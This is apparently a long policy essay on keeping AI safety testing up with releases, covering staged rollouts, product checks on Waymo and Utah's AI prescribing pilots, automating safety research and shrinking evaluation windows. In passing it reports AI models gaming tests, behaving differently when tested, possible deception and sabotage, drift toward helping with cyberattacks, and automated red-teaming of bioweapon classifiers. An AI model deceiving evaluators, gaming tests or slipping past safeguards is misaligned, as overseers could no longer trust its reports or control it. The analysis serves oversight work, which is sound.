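Another objection is that slow harms appear only after everyone has the product. Parents have sued the makers of companion chatbots over harms that they say built up over months of conversation, far longer than the first stage of most releases. Supporters can answer that a short delay for testing would have missed these harms too. That is true, but it supports longer studies, either before or during release. A developer that suspects a slow harm could keep a product with its first group of users for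 six months.

Few developers would want to wait that long while their rivals sell to everyone. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. But when Astra's staggered release annoyed users, he apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

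Developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A single rise in share price is weak evidence that caution pays, and OpenAI says that another pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost".

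OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. For now, each developer decides how long its own steps last.

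The last objection concerns models that keep learning after release. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they test and release it, so users get the model that the testers saw. A chatbot can remember a user's name with frozen weights by looking it up in a stored note. Under continual learning, conversations with users would change the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users after release. When it refuses to help with a possible cyberattack, users protest that they are security professionals, and they are usually telling the truth. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant has learned that users are happier when it gives in, and it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. The results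 of the tests run before release now describe an earlier version of the model. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, since the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them.

When the initiative published this in January 2026, continual learning had not reached the leading models at scale. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be retested, keeping detailed logs of what the model learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep the model safe. It also suggests that regulators monitor models continuously instead of approving them once. None of these methods is fully developed.

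Supporters of gradual release can argue that they are better prepared for this problem than people who rely on a single test, because they already watch models in use. But their method also assumes that the next million users will get the same model that behaved well with the first thousand. A developer could save the weights every day and go back to an earlier copy if the model got worse, but it would still have to notice the change and work out which copy was the last safe one.

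## The view that products should be checked, not models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think regulators and companies should check products, such as driverless taxis and prescription apps. They argue that the model is usually the wrong thing to judge because safety depends mostly on what people use AI for and what surrounds it. Their view differs from those of people who want to wait for tests and people who prefer gradual release, who disagree about when a developer should release a model.

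In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects on society but stayed under human control. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict what it will be like in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Someone who doubts the prediction can still apply the recommendation to a product such as a self-driving taxi.

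### The case for checking products

Narayanan and Kapoor give phishing as one example, in which a criminal writes an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. Its developer could train it to refuse both, but that would make it useless to marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in spam filters, browsers that warn about fake sites, and staff training.

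A good test score may also be a poor guide to how well a product will work. Epic, which sells medical-records software, reported good accuracy for a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers checked it on their hospital's patients in 2021, the program missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

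Supporters add that people rarely demand a full explanation of a technology before they trust it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness, so they rely on known doses, constant monitoring and long records of what goes wrong. Similarly, a city can find out how often driverless taxis hit pedestrians without understanding the billions of numbers in their software. The comparison is weaker for products whose models change every few months, because a good safety record applies only to the versions that were running at the time.

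The argument also depends on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and say that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what is technically possible. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar speed, regulators have time to check it product by product. In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence assumes that some level would.

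### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best safety record to examine. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. There were also 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

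Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which matters because the human rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. It then raises the estimate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would still be roughly three-quarters, down from 82%.

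The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, its researchers judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% lower, over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

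The close match on injuries is good evidence, since IIHS chose which crashes to count. But IIHS needed Waymo's mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. No other driverless-car company does this, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any of them. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Even 271 million miles of driving isn't enough to answer every safety question. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If the human rate were exactly one, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal accident rate was no higher.

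The record also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo had trouble in 2026. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that the company had no fix yet for one of the two faults.

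A crash count would not have included the freeway incidents, or a case in March when a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. But California could act without a crash rate. It could withdraw permission for one kind of road while Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

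In Utah, a much smaller trial allows AI to prescribe acne treatments. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Under such an agreement, Nolla Health offers first prescriptions for acne through an app that costs from $4.99 a month, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It serves adults and doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

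ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out how supervision loosens:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

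These numbers limit what the state can learn at each stage. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. If they find none in the next 500 either, that upper limit falls to about 0.5%. That may be good enough for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using if a rash appears, but one dangerous error in 200 patients would be far too many for a heart drug.

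Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is a limited measure, because the system and the clinician could both mistake another skin disease for acne, and a patient's skin may not improve even when they agree. A stronger study would compare how patients who used the system fared with how similar patients fared after seeing a dermatologist.

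The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), gives the state some protection. It lasts 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. Nolla may share patients' data with state-vetted auditors, with names and other identifying details removed. But Utah can relax only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

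In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April the state's medical licensing board urged the AI office to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of one way of delivering a service, and the pilot continued.

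Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. But the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests it received from January to September. Journalists obtained the request figures from the state, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes them. The agreement rate could be very different for easy requests than for all requests, so the company would need to publish which requests it counted.

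Utah is now drafting a permanent law. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The later stages of Nolla's pilot would not meet that definition, because the physician reviews the prescription only after the patient has it.

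### What a product check needs

Waymo and Nolla can collect useful evidence because each has a defined task, a way to count how often its product performs that task, a possible comparison group, and an authority that can withdraw permission. ChatGPT, used as a general assistant, has much less of this.

| | Waymo | Nolla's acne app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive passengers on city streets | Choose a skin treatment for an adult without severe acne | Almost any request |
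| Exposure | Driverless miles | Patients and prescriptions | Users and conversations, which mean different things for different tasks |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same areas | Clinicians' opinions so far; dermatologists' patients would be better | No single group |
| Permission | State regulators can restrict it | The state's agreement expires after 12 months | No American regulator licenses it |

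It is easy to overlook how much each product is used when comparing incident reports. If there are 50 reports of one assistant giving dangerous medical advice and five of another doing so, the first may have had 100 times as many medical conversations, which would make its rate a tenth of the other's. A regulator that saw only the reports would target the safer product.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains several ways real-world data can mislead. A company may measure the wrong thing, count events without counting the chances for them to happen, or apply results from one setting to another. The data may also depend on what the company recorded, or on choices it made while it had an interest in the result. For example, California's old reports on driverless-car tests listed how often the automation disengaged, and some people used them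 to rank companies even though the companies drove on different roads and reported in different ways.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written account of the claim a comparison is meant to support and the assumptions behind it. Evaluators would start with the claim, such as "this app causes no more serious skin reactions than a dermatologist does", and then specify the outcome, the patients, the comparison group and who may see the data. Lin and colleagues want companies to plan this before release because information that companies don't record may be impossible to recover later. They don't test the proposal, so its value for chatbots is unproven.

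The contract cannot solve the problem that the company running a product has both the best data and the strongest interest in a good result. Lin and colleagues would keep companies involved but require open methods and let independent researchers repeat the analysis where possible. Waymo comes fairly close to this by publishing its mileage and the list of crashes behind its figures.

### Objections and replies

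The most obvious objection to checking products is that a general assistant has no single use. The same person may ask ChatGPT about a rash, a tax form and a divorce. Supporters can reply that a regulator does not have to judge every use at once. It could start with health questions, require OpenAI to count them, and have doctors grade a random sample of the answers. Researchers could then compare people who used ChatGPT with similar people who used a search engine.

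Checking products works best for common uses with recognisable harms. It works badly when a single rare misuse could be catastrophic, because nobody can wait for enough cases to calculate a rate. It also misses harm that occurs before there is a product, such as the Hugging Face hack. Both kinds of danger require testing the model itself.

Another objection is that deployers can't inspect the models they buy, whereas Waymo develops its own driving system. The usual reply is that carmakers also buy parts they can't fully inspect, and test the finished car. But those tests can miss defects. Many carmakers installed airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata, and their own checks failed to reveal that the explosive inside could deteriorate over years of heat and humidity. The defect led to a recall of about 67 million airbags in the United States alone.

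A fault in a popular model could likewise reach hundreds of products, and each deployer might see too few failures to recognise a pattern. Deployers would therefore need more from developers than API access. A contract could require the developer to announce model changes in advance, keep the old version available while the deployer repeats its tests, and report faults that other customers have found.

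Critics also say adoption has been much too fast for product-by-product checks, and they point to ChatGPT's billion users. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such counts don't distinguish someone who asks one question a week from someone who works with AI all day, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a personal computer did. The slow rollouts of Waymo and Doctronic support their argument for safety-critical work. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020, and Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

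But slow adoption so far may not be a good guide to the future. *AI as Normal Technology* treats gradual effects as a sign that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that this doesn't follow, because the effects of something quite new could also be gradual at first. The disagreement matters less for present harms. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on problems AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

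AI can also be adopted quickly in one product and slowly in another for the same task. Nolla needs a physician's approval for each of its first 100 patients because it issues prescriptions. ChatGPT can look at a photograph of the same spots and recommend an over-the-counter cream to millions of people without a pilot, because the law treats such advice as information. A regulator that checks only licensed products would examine Nolla closely but not count the people who took ChatGPT's advice.

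## The view that safety research can be sped up

Safety research might also keep up with AI products by getting faster. Governments, companies and universities could put more people and money into it, or AI systems could do much of the work. Someone can hope for this and also want a developer to delay a release or a toymaker to test its toys. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who made the best-known case for speeding up one branch of safety research, now also wants AI development to slow down.

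### The race between interpretability and capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence." He starts from the fact that developers don't understand their own models in any detail. A programmer writes the code that lets a food-delivery app's customers tip the driver, but a chatbot's ability to summarise a financial document comes from training, which produces billions of numbers. Developers can't explain in detail how those numbers produce the summary.

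Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to ignorance of how models work inside. Testers can't rule out deception by talking to a model, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also find jailbreaks only by trying them, whereas researchers who could see inside a model might block them systematically. People who prefer to check products can object that doctors use anaesthetics safely without fully understanding them, but some models, unlike anaesthetics, behave differently when they are being tested.

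Amodei also had reasons to think the research could succeed. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one of its mid-sized models, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team hid a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models.

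But Amodei also thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived in 2027, researchers would have about two years to do five to ten years' work, and would need to work two and a half to five times as fast. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". This goal was more modest than a complete scan, because "most" problems may not include the worst one, but it was still years earlier than the date Amodei would bet on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned from trying to fully explain models to research that should help safety work within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

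Amodei wanted Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability. He warned them that Anthropic would try to use it to win customers in industries where a company must explain its decisions. He also asked academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, because much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. Neuroscientists in particular would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

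He wanted governments to regulate lightly. Nobody yet knew what a law requiring scans should specify, so companies would only have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He also wanted export controls to keep advanced chips from China. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, democracies could use some of that time to get interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems. So even in 2025 he was relying partly on extra time.

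### What public money could buy

Companies may neglect research that brings no quick profit, or that helps their competitors as much as themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, therefore wants the US government to pay for more of it. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* first proposes making interpretability a priority in the national plan for AI research. Congress would then fund it through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The funding could take the form of grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy tools that don't exist yet.

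FAS also wants agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts know things about national security that companies don't, so they could red-team a system meant for the military. Researchers could then look inside the model for the causes of its faults and help fix them.

FAS proposes that agencies buying AI for high-stakes work favour systems that people understand better. They could count a lack of understanding against a bid. Unlike a university grant, this would give developers a commercial reason to do the research. But an agency choosing between two chatbots would have to know which one its developer understands better, and no accepted scale exists. FAS admits that ranking systems this way is hard at present and that standard measures may be premature.

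Public money is also slow to arrive. Before anyone received a grant, the government would have to revise its research plan, agencies request the money, and Congress vote for it. Public funding is therefore better suited to research that may take five to ten years than to the tests a developer needs before its next release.

### Where AI could save time

Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether the model in a toy bear becomes less careful over an hour of conversation. She has to read earlier studies, choose experiments, write software that imitates children, run the conversations, grade the replies and check her conclusions. An AI system could read the studies in minutes, write the software in an hour or two and grade thousands of replies overnight. It could also run many versions of the experiment at the same time, and it would need fewer experiments if it chose better ones.

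These savings have a limit. Suppose the whole project takes ten weeks, and AI does six weeks' worth of it ten times as fast. The other four weeks, for trials with real families and for checking, stay the same. The project now takes 4.6 weeks, a little more than twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, which is two and a half times as fast, the bottom of the range that Amodei's dates required. Researchers can't hurry some studies at all, such as one that follows a chatbot's users for months to see whether they become lonelier.

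Anthropic has let a model carry out whole research projects. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks, including three for privacy violations. In all ten cases, Claude found fixes that improved the scores without making the models less capable. However, Anthropic had told Claude to improve these scores, so the result doesn't establish how the models would treat a real customer's private information.

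### A red-teaming goal met early

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and added a public list of safety goals with target dates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so the promise rests on its reputation. Two goals that Anthropic met by April were fairly easy to verify and not very demanding: it launched some security research projects and finished an internal report on how long it keeps data.

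Anthropic also set a harder goal for red-teaming. Hundreds of people have taken part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The company wanted an internal method that would match or beat all of them together at finding ways past the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Because this was a research problem, it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

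Anthropic tested whether the automated system's findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from the bug bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. That is a better standard than a benchmark score, because the bounty hunters were real attackers with a financial reason to try hard. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran both halves of the comparison and judged the result, and "more substantial" is open to interpretation. An outside evaluator could settle the matter by grading both sets of findings without knowing which came from people.

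The achievement is still the clearest sign that automation can speed up a piece of safety work. It covers only one step, finding the holes in one kind of safeguard. Anthropic must then close those holes without blocking biology students who ask ordinary questions.

### How well alignment training carries over

A fix does little good in a consumer product if it works only in the situation researchers trained the model for. A model trained on a thousand questions about matches might pass a test on matches and still tell a child how to light a gas stove.

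Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measured rate, but it is more believable because Anthropic has little to gain from publishing it.

It also matters which models people mean. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The essay appeared in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If evhub's worry is right, quick progress on the faults of current models could make developers overconfident about the next generation.

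### When capability research speeds up too

A model that can choose good experiments for a safety team can also choose them for the team building the next model. Suppose six years of safety work and three years of capability work remain. If AI makes both three times as fast, the safety work takes two years and the capability work takes one, so the safety work still finishes after the capability work.

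There are signs that capability research is already speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. METR later had access to the company's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

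Supporters of automated research can reply that companies decide what their AI researchers work on. If a developer gave most of its automated labour to safety, safety research would speed up more than capability research. But its rivals would be using their automated labour to build better products, which is why Amodei now wants to hold back capability research as well.

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

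In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. He calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous" and wants a pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much alignment work is left. Nobody can measure that directly, but the longer estimate looks more likely if alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

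Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei wants the company to lead so that others copy its safety practices, and he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. As evidence that others copy it, he says rivals become interested in a practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for the copying to make up for the extra speed.

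### Who checks the results

Even if AI helped only with safety research, it might produce results faster than people could check them. Checking would then limit the pace of the research.

The need to test ideas may slow safety research less than some other fields, because a safety researcher can often test a hypothesis on a computer, while a biologist may need months in a laboratory. A longer list of untested ideas can also be an improvement if the new ideas are good.

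Some safety results are much easier to check than others. When an automated red-teamer finds a jailbreak, a person can confirm it by trying it. If the system reports that a model has no jailbreaks left, nobody can confirm this even with a thousand tries. AI is therefore likely to speed up the search for faults more than it speeds up the decision that a model is safe enough to release.

AI could also do some of the checking. Other models could repeat an experiment and look for mistakes, and people could examine a random sample of the work. This would help less if the models tended to miss the same mistakes, and it could fail badly if they deliberately misled the people relying on them. Anthropic takes the second possibility seriously enough to have committed to writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

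Researchers can also withhold some tests from the AI that does the research. For example, after Claude had raised a model's scores on the three privacy benchmarks, a separate team could give the model a customer's medical records in an unfamiliar product and see what it revealed. People would have to keep writing such tests, because a test is no longer independent once a developer has used it to choose between fixes.

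## Is testing falling behind the release schedule?

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, but only days for a new model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends.

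OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Axios did not name the testers who complained in July 2026 that they were given days instead of weeks to test, and it did not quote a reply from any developer about test periods.

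Testers know how long they had, so their accounts deserve some weight, but the drop from six months to a few days compares two different measures. Six months is the whole period in which OpenAI tested GPT-4, while a few days is how long some testers say they had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, but its system card doesn't state how long they had access. At least one evaluator, METR, had more than a few days with o3. Its work took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR.

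### What developers and evaluators disclose

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest public list of test periods. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries. It covers only tests whose length was disclosed. The table below adds two later models, using METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

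| Model | Release | Length of external testing | Access given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | Early checkpoints |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About ten weeks before release, inferred from dates | Checkpoints from several stages of training |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks | Checkpoints from 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo: under a week | An early checkpoint |
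| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks | Two checkpoints, with the model's written reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute: three working days; Apollo: undisclosed | Apollo received two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (limited), July 2026 (general) | METR: undisclosed | The final version, one without guardrails, and written reasoning |
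| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo: three days | A near-final checkpoint, with written reasoning for two days |

Test periods grew at one evaluator and shrank at another, so these figures don't show a steady decline. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, and three weeks with GPT-5 about a year after o1-preview. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 less than three months later. The evaluators ran different tests, so a change from one row to the next may only reflect a change of evaluator.

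Most of the periods are short, though, by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. The testing of GPT-5 came close to that standard, as METR first had access 20 business days before the release and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Astra's system card describes alignment tests by the UK institute and hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, but doesn't state how long either set of tests took.

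### What evaluators can do in a few days

Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly find obvious faults, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try simple attacks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed.

METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates the problem. METR received a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November. The evaluation nominally took two weeks, but METR collected most of its published results after the warning.

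Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. It did report on Astra after three days, but concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the period was so short.

Even if the test period stays the same, it becomes less adequate as models take on longer tasks. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked for up to 12 hours before building a working attack on a well-protected operating system. An evaluator with three days could run six such attempts one after another. Running hundreds would require many simultaneous attempts, but evaluators often share one connection with a cap on requests.

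A rough calculation shows how much the cap matters. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task, and its suite had 170 tasks. If a connection could handle a million tokens a minute, one attempt at every task with the full allowance would take almost four days, or about 15 if four evaluators shared the connection equally. METR found only by trying the large allowance that the model gained little beyond five million tokens per attempt. With a five-million-token allowance, it could have finished in under three days on the shared connection.

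Better access to a model can partly make up for lost testing time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and white-box access lets evaluators see the model's full internal computation. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, an evaluator who sees only replies has to ask the same question hundreds of times to measure that rate. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can make a good estimate from far fewer replies.

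Developers have reasons to limit both access and time. Someone with internal data could work out parts of a model's design, and a longer evaluation takes up staff time and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control the risk of leaks much as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They also acknowledge that a model may change a good deal over 20 business days, in which case a longer test would describe a version nobody will use.

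Testing can also end before a product's safeguards are final. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks.

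### Who pays for harder tests

Evaluators also need money for harder tests, because strong models exhaust the existing ones. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR usually times a task by paying people to do it. To add one 40-hour task, it would have to pay a programmer for a full working week, and probably pay several to get a reliable figure.

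Hacking tests can cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said he would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, and would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One AI company told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

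Evaluators can't simply insist on better terms, since developers give them access voluntarily. OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to submit their findings for written approval before publication, and the company says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators and says payment never depends on the results. METR refuses payment but accepts free access and tokens.

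METR (2026) said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a developer they depend on. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It shared private material with METR for a review of the report. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, but a less established evaluator might worry more about losing access.

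### How a backlog builds up

AI companies now release models close together. When Astra launched on 3 September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 (Willison (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 19 days later, on the day METR published its report on Claude Opus 5.5. One new model a week is therefore a reasonable assumption for a busy period.

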